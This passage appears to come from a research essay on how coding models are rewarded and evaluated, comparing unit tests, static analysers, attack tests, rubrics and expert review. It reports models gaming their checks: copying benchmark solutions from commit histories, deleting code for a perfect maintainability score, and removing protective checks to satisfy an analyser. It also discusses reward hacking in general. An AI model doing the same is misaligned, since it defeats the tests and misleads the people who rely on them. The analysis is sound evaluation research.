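| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that was rejecting ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check. The agent's patch disabled the check in the situation described in the bug report, which removed the false error but made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests included no such points.

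The cases that couldn't be decided are more relevant to the comparison with experts. In one, Matplotlib, a plotting library, couldn't save certain figures to a file because one part of them couldn't be saved. The agent's patch left that part empty when the figure was loaded again, while the human fix kept it accessible. The bug report doesn't specify which behaviour the project wanted. Two researchers who had the report, the code, the tests and the official fix couldn't tell whether the patch was right, though a Matplotlib maintainer might have known at once.

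If wrong patches are equally common among the uninspected patches, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and the agents' scores were about 6 points too high. That estimate counts none of the undecidable patches as wrong, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

Stronger tests give a higher estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated extra tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These were designed to exercise code that the original tests missed and to reject deliberately faulty patches that the original tests accepted. They rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

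Some of those rejected patches were correct, however. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. They moved eight from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper or the wording of a message. They moved three from correct to wrong because they could name an input that the official fix handled and the patch didn't. Of the 55 patches they then counted as wrong, 32 had failed a test of something that the bug report may not require. A language model made that last judgement, so it needs checking too, and all the patches were for Django. Still, the results suggest that a stricter test suite can accept fewer wrong patches but reject more correct ones.

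### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks mainly concern tests that are too strict. For SWE-bench Verified, the company picked the 138 problems its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

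In one task, the model must add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem correctly but names its function something else fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical routine. Its tests cover all three bugs, although the description mentions only one.

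The very different samples may explain why this result seems to conflict with METR's single false rejection in 27 issues. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be overrepresented. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. In 2024, 93 developers had already screened these tasks for this kind of fault, which reduced the number of bad tests but did not eliminate them.

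In training, an unfair test wastes a problem and also teaches the model the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes 16 correct solutions to the diagram task, and only one happens to call its function `get_annotation`. That attempt scores 1 and the others 0, so the advantage formula gives it +3.87 and each of the other 15 −0.26, which trains the model to use that name. A model that has seen the official fix can pass such a test even more easily. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require an undocumented parameter, `edit_only`, and reports that GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes while working on the problem. Rewarding that attempt reinforces memory of the project's history more than programming skill.

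OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

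Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, or prompts that were misleading or left out a requirement. Others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named thin coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The human reviewers were thus more likely to notice what a test left out. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, then broken tasks that it passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models optimised to pass tests sometimes do so without solving the task at all, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied their SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories.

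### Why a fixed gap is worse than a noisy rater

Test-based rewards and expert judgement are both often wrong, but random mistakes affect training very differently from repeated ones. Suppose a model repeatedly writes pairs of programs, one with a safe database query and one with a query open to injection, and a rater gives 1 point to the program they prefer. The rater chooses the safe one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The tests contain no unusual names, so both programs always pass.

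| Pairs judged | Rater: average lead of the safe program | Rater: typical random variation | Tests: lead of the safe program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | ±0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 points | ±9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 points | ±92 | 0 |

A rater's verdict on one pair is very weak evidence of which program they favour, but 100 pairs leave hardly any doubt, because the favoured program's lead grows in proportion to the number of pairs while the random variation grows only with its square root. Repeating the tests adds no information, because every run gives the same result.

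Test-based rewards can do worse than score the safe and injectable programs equally. If the model is less practised at writing safe queries and makes a small slip in 5% of them, the tests penalise those slips, and the injectable program would finish 500 points ahead over 10,000 pairs. The tests would then steadily reward the vulnerable code, even though no test directly favours it.

Adding random test inputs helps only if some of them expose errors that the existing tests miss. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of relu, a function common in neural networks that returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A program that always returns zero is wrong, but a million random negative numbers won't reveal the error, while a single positive number will. They found that KernelBench,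 a benchmark in which models write fast numerical routines, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs weren't varied enough.

Experts have this advantage only when their mistakes are independent, because shared blind spots accumulate just as the tests' gaps do. Maintainers may also share a prejudice against code that looks machine-made. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that most maintainers gave no reason for dismissing such contributions, and that the stated reasons ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". By contrast, the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost* (Roy, 2026) didn't treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They cared more about whether someone had explained and checked the change and would take responsibility for it afterwards. People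 may describe themselves as fairer than they are, so it is safer to hide the author's identity, as METR did, although a recognisable style could still reveal that a model wrote the code.

| | Test-based reward | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Behaviour on the inputs in the tests | Whatever the expert notices, including design and fit with the project |
| Cost | Work to set up each project, then mainly computing time | Paid time for every judgement |
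| Speed | Often minutes, with many runs in parallel | Minutes to hours for each attempt |
| Random error | Low once developers remove unstable tests | High for one rater, lower for several independent ones |
| Systematic error | Faults that no test covers, and demands missing from the request | Shared blind spots, a liking for long answers, prejudice about style |
| Vulnerability to optimisation | High wherever the tests have a gap, because the same exploit works every time | Lower if experts read new code closely, but training can favour mistakes that they miss |

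The last row compares tests with experts who read the code. A reward model or LLM judge used in place of these experts also consistently misses certain kinds of problems.

### Which signal for which task

Test-based rewards have a better record than expert judgement. SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 41% to 97% in a year and a half, and even allowing generously for memorised solutions and faulty tasks, some of that rise almost certainly reflects real improvement. Companies don't reveal how much of it came from test-based rewards, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for passing every test made its programs more correct, while rewarding it using a crude imitation of human judgement barely helped.

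Test-based rewards already contain some expert judgement, because maintainers wrote most of the tests in SWE-bench to protect their own projects. Anyone can rerun and inspect those tests, so two laboratories that disagree about a score can look at the failing line. They have no such way to check a maintainer's feeling that a patch is clumsy, and in METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. When an engineer finds a gap in the tests, one new test closes it for every later attempt, whereas correcting a blind spot in raters means retraining all of them.

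The argument for experts gets stronger as models improve. If every attempt at a problem has a 97% chance of passing, all 16 attempts in a group will pass about 61% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them, even if some of the programs are elegant and others dangerous. Developers respond with harder problems, but these don't help the model distinguish a good solution from a poor one that also works. Experts can still rank the 16 programs. They can also decide cases like the Matplotlib patch, where the right behaviour depends on what the project's maintainers want and tests based on the bug report can't reveal it.

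Tests are the natural choice when someone can state the right answer in advance and a program can check it. Examples include competitive programming, file conversion, numerical routines that can be compared with a slower, trusted version, and bugs that a developer can reproduce on demand. On these tasks, an expert reading the code would usually be slower and less accurate than the tests.

Experts have more to offer when the request is vague, when the code will live for years in a shared project, or when the danger comes from an input that nobody thought to try. Tidying existing code is an extreme case. A developer who asks a model to replace the 40 duplicated lines in Version B with a call to the helper wants the program to behave exactly as before, so no ordinary behavioural test should go from failing to passing. The pass-to-pass tests can show that the model broke nothing, but they would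 also pass if the patch left the duplicate in place.

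## Why quality and security are hard to score automatically

Software can find the duplicate that those pass-to-pass tests would miss. A clone detector compares the functions in a project and reports matching passages, and nobody has to specify which routine to look for. Other tools count branches, trace unsafe queries or attack the finished program. If these tools scored maintainability and security as reliably as tests score correctness, developers would have little reason to pay experts.

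Code quality and security are hard to score automatically for four reasons. Code quality depends partly on the project the code joins. Poor structure causes problems that appear only when someone changes the code. A secure program has to withstand every attack, including attacks nobody has tried. And a model that optimises a fixed metric can improve its score without improving the code. Researchers have found partial solutions to all four problems, but many of these solutions need an expert to write the check first.

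### What complexity metrics count

The oldest automatic measures of maintainability are based on a program's structure. Cyclomatic complexity, introduced in 1976, is the number of decisions in a function, such as loops and `if` statements, plus one.

The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to try to measure how hard code is to follow. The score rises by one for each break in the straight-line flow and by another one for each level of nesting, so a condition inside a loop adds more than the same condition on its own. A long list of simple alternatives counts as a single break, although it can raise cyclomatic complexity a lot.

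The Maintainability Index combines several counts:

index = 171 − 5.2 × ln(volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 × ln(lines)

Volume here is Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. A higher index is supposed to mean more maintainable code.

We can calculate all three for the invoice function. Suppose the 40 lines that Version B copies contain a loop over the database rows, and the loop contains one condition for foreign currencies and another for tax-exempt customers. Suppose also that the volume is 60 for Versions A and C and 1,000 for Version B.

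| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, injectable query | 3 | 1 | 0 | 132 |
| B, copied helper | 42 | 4 | 5 | 74 |
| C, safe and uses the helper | 3 | 1 | 0 | 132 |

The metrics rank C above B, as a reviewer would, but for a different reason. A reviewer objects to B because it duplicates the original helper, and none of these metrics measures duplication. They penalize B for its loop and conditions, so they would score the helper about the same, though nobody objects to it. Like a flat penalty on length, the metrics would also penalize C for a useful permission check.

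Length accounts for most of the 58-point gap in the index between B and C. The number of lines contributes 43 points, and volume, which also rises with length, contributes 15. The extra decisions contribute less than one.

These metrics have some connection to human judgement. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined ten studies of people trying to understand code, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity took longer to understand, and people rated them as harder. The results were mixed for whether people answered questions about the code correctly, and for physical measures such as brain activity. Cognitive complexity was still an improvement on older metrics. The paper describes an earlier study in which none of 121 measures, including cyclomatic complexity, correlated significantly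 with understanding.

Longer functions usually have more branches and take longer to read, so a complexity score may mostly measure length. Researchers can check this by controlling for size, which in effect compares functions of similar length. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) did so in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* with 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair matched a human-written function with versions that language models had generated from its description. After controlling for size, they found that complexity metrics carried little signal. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that call language models, where 42 of 52 candidate metrics added nothing beyond code size. Eight of the other ten counted the distinct elements in a program rather than the amount of code.

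Improta and colleagues related the metrics to authorship and to defects reported by static analysers, not to people's ratings, so their results don't refute the 2020 meta-analysis. But they do make complexity a doubtful reward, because a model can lower it just by writing less. The models they studied wrote functions with roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. This gave the models a better Maintainability Index, which Improta and colleagues attribute to the shorter code rather than to better engineering.

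*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared files that were probably AI-generated with similar human-written ones. It found no significant difference in length and only small differences in structure. Measures of length and structure would probably miss most of the reasons maintainers reject agents' patches.

### Rules that depend on the project

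A static analyser can check code against hundreds of rules, but the rules that matter vary by project. In the human-written Python that Improta and colleagues examined, one rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 reported defects. The rule flags code that uses a part of a class whose name starts with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal. Many mature projects do this on purpose. In C, one rule against two neighbouring parameters of the same type accounted for 96.2% of the "interface" defects in human-written code, although functions in C's standard library break it.

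A project can switch off the rules it doesn't want, and formatting tools already settle most arguments about layout. Requirements that the maintainers haven't written down are harder to score automatically. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, wanted to omit certain fields from the output under some conditions. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other programs relied on. A reviewer pointed this out and suggested adding a parameter instead.

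The reviewer needed to know the project to see the problem. But once the reviewer had stated it, a test could check for it by running code written for the old format. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, built a benchmark on this idea. They used a language model to extract individual requests from review comments on merged pull requests. For each usable request, an agent found a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there, and wrote one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement.

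The agent also had to write two repairs, one that fixed the bug but violated the requirement and one that satisfied both. The two repairs showed that the requirement went beyond the bug report and that a model could meet it. The researchers ran every combination to confirm the results, then inspected all the surviving tasks by hand. The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34.3%) failed the test of the reviewer's requirement, even though the models had been told the requirement in words. When the researchers left it out, about half of the working repairs violated it. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, stating the requirement raised the share of tasks on which it passed both tests from 41.3% to 52.8%.

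So much of what reviewers know can be checked automatically. The other models' repair rates fell by 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points when they had to meet the extra requirement, but each model had only one attempt per task, so some of that drop may be chance. The models did worst on requirements that went beyond the reported failure. When a reviewer had asked for a fix to cover related cases too, 46.3% to 63.0% of the three stronger models' working repairs did so.

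The benchmark also shows the limits of this approach, because its filters removed vague requests, requests about naming and formatting, and any that a test couldn't verify. It therefore leaves out comments like "This is hard to follow" and much of what the maintainers in METR's study called poor quality. Each task tests only one requirement, so a repair that passes could still violate other requirements that a reviewer would have raised.

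A reviewer's comment about the duplicate in Version B would get through the filters if it described the behaviour required. "A change to the tax rule must reach every screen" does this, while "Don't copy the helper" is about how the code is written. A test could temporarily change the tax rate in the helper and check whether the function's totals also change, which Version C would pass and Version B would fail.

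### Costs that appear later

If maintainability is how easily developers can change code, the most direct way to measure it is to change the code and see what happens. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with coding agents. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent has to add features to the program it wrote earlier.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on program structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rework it twice. The agent never sees the tests or the upcoming requirements, and it doesn't get a record of its earlier reasoning, so it has to work from its existing code.

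Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few large functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and ten functions of 16 lines each, with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 120 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent keeps adding conditions to the large function instead of writing new functions, erosion rises.

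None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, repeating nearly identical code for each of seven options. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, although the agents were changing a much smaller share of the code by then.

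| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 473 human-run Python projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The human projects also declined, but more slowly, and erosion rose in 53% of them. The speeds aren't quite comparable, because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature while a human commit may change a single line. The difference in level is harder to dismiss, even though the agents were writing new command-line tools and many of the human projects were large and established.

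The benchmark doesn't establish that erosion caused the later failures or higher costs. Later checkpoints require more and involve a bigger program, so some decline would occur even with good code. Telling the models to avoid wasteful patterns improved the structure of their code without improving the results. For GPT-5.5, it cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main obstacle, reducing it should have raised the pass rate.

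Kadam offers some evidence that code erosion falls as models improve, even without special instructions. Among the thirteen models he tested, those that solved more long repository tasks produced much less erosion on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. He also describes a study that distinguishes structural scores from how easy code is to change. In it, some agent systems wrote code with a high Maintainability Index that stopped working correctly when the requirements changed.

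A trial with human developers gives less cause for alarm. *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg and colleagues, tested 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the results without AI help. Those who inherited AI-assisted code were not significantly slower than those who inherited code written without it. However, the trial covered one round of changes to one application, and people supervised the assistants, whereas SlopCodeBench measures damage that builds up over several rounds without supervision.

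Training could in principle reward maintainability without an expert reading the code. After each attempt, an agent would make a fixed series of changes to the code, and hidden tests would score the result. But if a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each one needs four further changes, training takes 80 agent runs instead of 16. The score also depends on the skill of the agent making the changes, which might easily handle code that would confuse a person, or struggle with code that a person would find easy.

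Real projects produce similar evidence in the course of normal work, but slowly. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests tracking how often changes fail, how long developers take to modify code after something breaks, and how much effort reviewers spend, but it presents these as promising measures that still need validation. The results also come too late for most training, since a model's developers have probably replaced it by the time a reward arrives six months after the attempt.

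### Looking for every possible attack

A functional test can show that a program returns the right invoices for a particular customer, but no finite set of tests can show that it will never return the wrong ones to anyone. One successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but the program may still be insecure even if a hundred attacks fail.

Static analysers examine the code itself instead of trying inputs one at a time. The simplest search for risky patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption routine. More sophisticated ones, including CodeQL, can trace data from places where outsiders can supply it, such as a web form, through assignments and function calls. They report a weakness if the data reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a recognised safeguard.

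In Version A, the customer's name goes from the form into the joined string and then to the database, so an analyser with the right rules would report an injection. In Version C, the name reaches the database separately from the command, which the rules treat as safe. But the analyser has to recognise both where the data enters the program and where it reaches the database. If the project sends its queries through its own function, which the rules don't cover, the analyser may miss the flaw. If the program has already checked the name against a fixed list of customers, the analyser may report a danger that doesn't exist. A missing login check, like the one in Home Assistant, often involves no suspicious flow of data.

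Static analysers have high error rates. Kadam cites a study in which CodeQL detected 27 of 120 (22.5%) Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. In another study, an analyser for C and C++ flagged 52% of the changes that introduced real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant to the vulnerability. The tools also disagree. On the same model-written programs, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%.

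Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and the reward is based on an analyser that detects 22.5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 45 | 155 |
| Safe programs | 40 | 760 |

Among the 915 programs without a warning, 17% are vulnerable, compared with 20% of all programs. A reward for having no warnings would therefore carry little information about security, and nearly half of the programs it penalised would be safe.

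Some analysers do much better on the weaknesses they were designed for. CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, reported that 96% of its detector's warnings were correct and that the detector found 79% of the insecure code. When a later group reran the detector on the benchmark's own vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562 of 1,916, or 29%. The 79% comes from the detector's developers and the 29% from tests on extracted fragments, so neither figure is an independent measure of how the detector performs on whole programs.

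The alternative is to attack the running code. In CWEval, experts write separate tests for function and security for each task. BaxBench has models build the server side of a web application and then runs complete attacks on it. For Version A, such a test would enter `x' OR '1'='1` as a customer's name and check that no invoices come back. Version A would fail and Version C would pass, regardless of which functions the query had passed through.

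Both benchmarks give credit only for secure programs that also work. Kadam reports that many published techniques for making code secure reduced the share of programs that were both working and secure by more than half, because they sacrificed functionality.

In his October 2026 measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote working and secure code on 74.85% of the CWEval tasks and 58.54% of the BaxBench tasks, while the much weaker gpt-oss-120b did so on 45.02% and 26.38%. Scores across his thirteen models rose closely in line with general programming ability, so these attack tests measure something that improves as models do. Models also still have much room to improve on such tests. On a newer benchmark based on 150 real vulnerabilities, the best of six leading agents produced working and secure code on 25.1% of the tasks.

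An attack test still covers only the attacks its author thought of. A program that removes apostrophes from names would block the injection above but might be vulnerable to a variant without apostrophes. For some weaknesses, forbidding the unsafe construction altogether is a stronger option. A project can ban joined queries and accept only the form in Version C. This rule is easy to check, and code that follows it consistently is protected against injection through customers' names without anyone listing the possible attacks. However, the rule also rejects harmless joined queries, and developers can't use a rule like this to determine who should be allowed to read an error log.

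### When a model works towards the metric

A metric can track quality well in ordinary code but stop doing so once a model is optimized for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a model optimized to lower Version B's complexity score could split the 40 copied lines into three functions, one each for the loop, currency and tax. The highest cyclomatic complexity would fall from 4 to 2, but the tax rule would still appear twice.

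Kadam rated 440 model-written programs for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale, and compared his ratings with the number of maintainability issues that the analyser SonarQube found. The rank correlation was −0.81, so programs with fewer issues generally got higher ratings. This is the best evidence for analyser scores, and much stronger than any known for cyclomatic complexity, but it rests largely on one person's taste. A second engineer rated most of the same programs, and Kadam's ratings agreed less closely with that engineer's (0.66) than with the analyser's results.

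He then let models act on the analysers' reports. In one arrangement, a model revised its code up to three times and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and had fewer findings. In the other, the model wrote four separate programs and he used the analysers only to pick the best. Each arrangement used four model calls. An LLM judge, a language model that grades code, then scored the results. The figures here are for Claude Opus 5.5.

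| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | LLM judge's score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.37 | 4.30 |
| Best of four attempts | 15.32 | 4.73 |
| Revised to satisfy the analysers | 7.81 | 4.53 |

Revising the code left half as many issues as picking the best of four, yet the judge scored the revised code lower, and the same thing happened with the other three models. Human raters found no clear difference between the two methods, scoring the revised programs 0.14 points lower with a margin of error of about 0.26. The extra reduction in issues therefore brought no improvement in the scores from people or from another model. The revised programs still scored above the single attempt on three of the four models.

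Some ways of satisfying an analyser make code worse. Kadam's review includes repairs that CodeQL passed but reviewers rejected, and deleted code that earned a perfect maintainability score. In one security study, models repeatedly revised programs. Security deteriorated unnoticed in 12.5% of runs without an analyser and in 20.8% of runs where an analyser had to approve each revision. The analyser's rules detected dangerous code but not the removal of protective checks.

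These problems aren't limited to software tools. Wen and colleagues found that human evaluators also approved more wrong programs after a model had trained on a crude imitation of their judgement. Experts can notice a new trick and start rejecting it, while an analyser keeps approving it until someone writes a new rule. Kadam recommends keeping at least one measure out of the optimisation and using it only to check the result. If the analyser's count improves and the separate measure doesn't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the analyser without writing better code.

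### Checks that still need an expert

Many checks that run automatically began with an expert's decision. The versions of the invoice function show how much each kind of check requires.

| Check | What someone must supply for this task | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detector | Nothing | B, because it matches the helper |
| Static analyser | Nothing, though specialists wrote its general rules | A, if the rules cover the route to the database |
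| Attack test | A malicious name and the correct response to it | A |
| Test based on a review comment | The requirement that tax changes reach every screen | B |
| Functional test | The requirement to return an empty list | D |

Writing a check once takes far less time than judging every attempt. If an expert needed two hours per task to write attack tests and project requirements, 5,000 tasks would take 10,000 hours. The earlier estimate for rating a million attempts was 167,000 hours. Developers could also reuse the checks in the next training run. For requirements that can be tested, writing checks is probably a better use of an expert's time than comparing pairs of programs.

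Language models are also taking over some of the test writing. SWE-Gate's agents wrote tests from reviewers' comments, and people checked them. Automated systems can already find vulnerabilities that nobody has described to them. In August 2025, the systems competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in open-source software and 18 that they hadn't. Language models have become considerably more capable since then.

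A system like this could serve as an attacker during training, and a successful attack would be solid evidence against a program whether a person or a machine devised it. That would remove much of the need for experts to invent malicious inputs. It works best where the failure is obvious, as when a program writes past the end of its memory and crashes, which is a fault in any project. An automated attacker could also easily discover that anyone on the network can open the Home Assistant log page. But some programs publish their logs on purpose, so someone who knows the project has to decide whether this one should.

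## Rubrics, learned judges and AI reviewers

A Home Assistant maintainer could say in one sentence whether the log page should be public. But a training run raises thousands of such questions, each about a different program, and no maintainer has time to answer them all. Developers have three ways to apply a small amount of expert judgement to many programs.

| Method | What the expert supplies | What the machine does | Where it breaks |
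|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Criteria and weights for a task | Checks every attempt against each criterion | Faults and good solutions that the expert didn't foresee |
| Learned judge | Preferences between pairs of programs | Predicts which program the expert would prefer | Habits that merely went along with the preferred code, such as more comments |
| AI reviewer | Instructions, and verdicts on a sample to check its work | Reads the change, sometimes runs it, and accepts or rejects it | Faults that it overlooks every time |

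The methods overlap, since a language model often applies the rubric, and developers can train an AI reviewer on experts' preferences.

### A rubric with blockers

Version A scored 6 out of 10 on the invented rubric for the invoice function, although it exposes every customer's invoices. Because the points were added up, clear naming and a correct empty list partly made up for the exposed data. One solution is to make some criteria blockers, which an attempt must meet to score any points.

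| Criterion | Points | Blocker | Checked by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name sent separately from the query | 4 | yes | attack test | no | yes | yes |
| Empty list when there are no invoices | 3 | yes | functional test | yes | yes | yes |
| Existing helper called | 2 | no | LLM judge with the project open | yes | no | yes |
| Clear naming | 1 | no | LLM judge | yes | yes | yes |
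| Simple sum | | | | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Score with blockers | | | | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Version D also scores 0 because it crashes when a customer has no invoices.

The blockers also raise Version B's advantage in a group of all four versions, from +0.17 under the simple sum to +0.77, because two of the other versions drop to zero. Training would therefore reinforce the copied helper fairly strongly until the model stopped writing programs like A and D. Then B would be the weakest attempt, and training would start to discourage it.

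Wrongly failing an attempt on a single blocker reduces its score to zero, and the risk of this grows with each blocker added. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of good attempts, independently of the others, a flawless attempt would have an 18% chance of scoring zero with ten blockers and a 33% chance with twenty. It therefore makes sense to check blockers with tests where possible and use the LLM judge for criteria worth only a few points.

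### FrontierCode

Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode this way at Cognition. More than 20 developers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. At that rate, 5,000 training tasks would take 200,000 hours, more than the 167,000 estimated earlier for rating a million attempts. Rubrics this careful therefore save expert time only if they are used to grade a very large number of attempts.

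The rubrics use ordinary tests to check behaviour and the project's own build and style commands to check tidiness. If the agent wrote tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Limits on the files and lines changed catch unrelated edits. For readability and design, a language model scores the change against a written instruction, and the criterion passes if the score is high enough.

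Another tool, mutagent, handles overly strict tests, such as those OpenAI found that accept only one function name. It has a language model adjust the tests, or the code around them, to fit the names an attempt uses, and then runs the adjusted tests as usual. Correct solutions that use different names can then pass, but a mistake by the language model could change what the tests check.

Maintainers can use a rubric to catch problems that a behavioural test would miss. In one task, a C++ project prints warnings in many places, and the agent must send them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each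 of these warnings will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 scored zero for it. Another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed the problem later. A rubric applies one person's standard consistently, but it can't show whether other experts share it.

A rubric's author looks for gaps in it by acting as a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to get a passing score with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions of varying quality test whether scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Cognition's agent, Devin, then looks for other ways to exploit the rubric, and a researcher reviews every task.

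Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy, which they describe in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Cognition made the measurements itself and keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later revision, but it takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and so doesn't confirm them independently.

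Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. All the models that Cognition compared scored lower than before.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
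| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The tasks became larger and the standards stricter at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to quality alone. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent would fix both.

Experts writing these rubrics often found problems in code that people had already merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding cases the accepted change had missed. In one task, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, and a person confirmed it before Cognition told the maintainers.

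### Rubrics written by models

FrontierCode is a benchmark, and 40 hours per task is a long time to spend on training data. Researchers who use rubrics as rewards have looked for ways to have a language model write them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a general method in which a model is given a question and a reference answer and told to write weighted criteria in four groups: essential, important, optional, and common pitfalls. The expert then supplies only the reference answer. If Version C were the reference for the invoice function, a capable model would probably detect that Version C sends the name separately. It would be less likely to infer that the company sometimes changes its tax rule, which is why the copied helper matters.

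*SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. A language model reads the bug report and the repository and writes a weighted rubric for that bug. The criteria can name the files or functions the agent should find and the kind of edit it should make. They can also require the agent to avoid repeating useless checks and to finish within a reasonable number of steps. A reward model uses the rubric to score the agent's work along the way, which gives the agent more feedback to learn from than a single pass or fail at the end. But these criteria mostly describe how to reach a fix efficiently, so an agent could meet all of them and still write a query that is open to injection.

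*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the job, as overfitting to a brittle rubric. A rubric is one guess at what the expert wants, and a model trained on it for long enough will learn its peculiarities.

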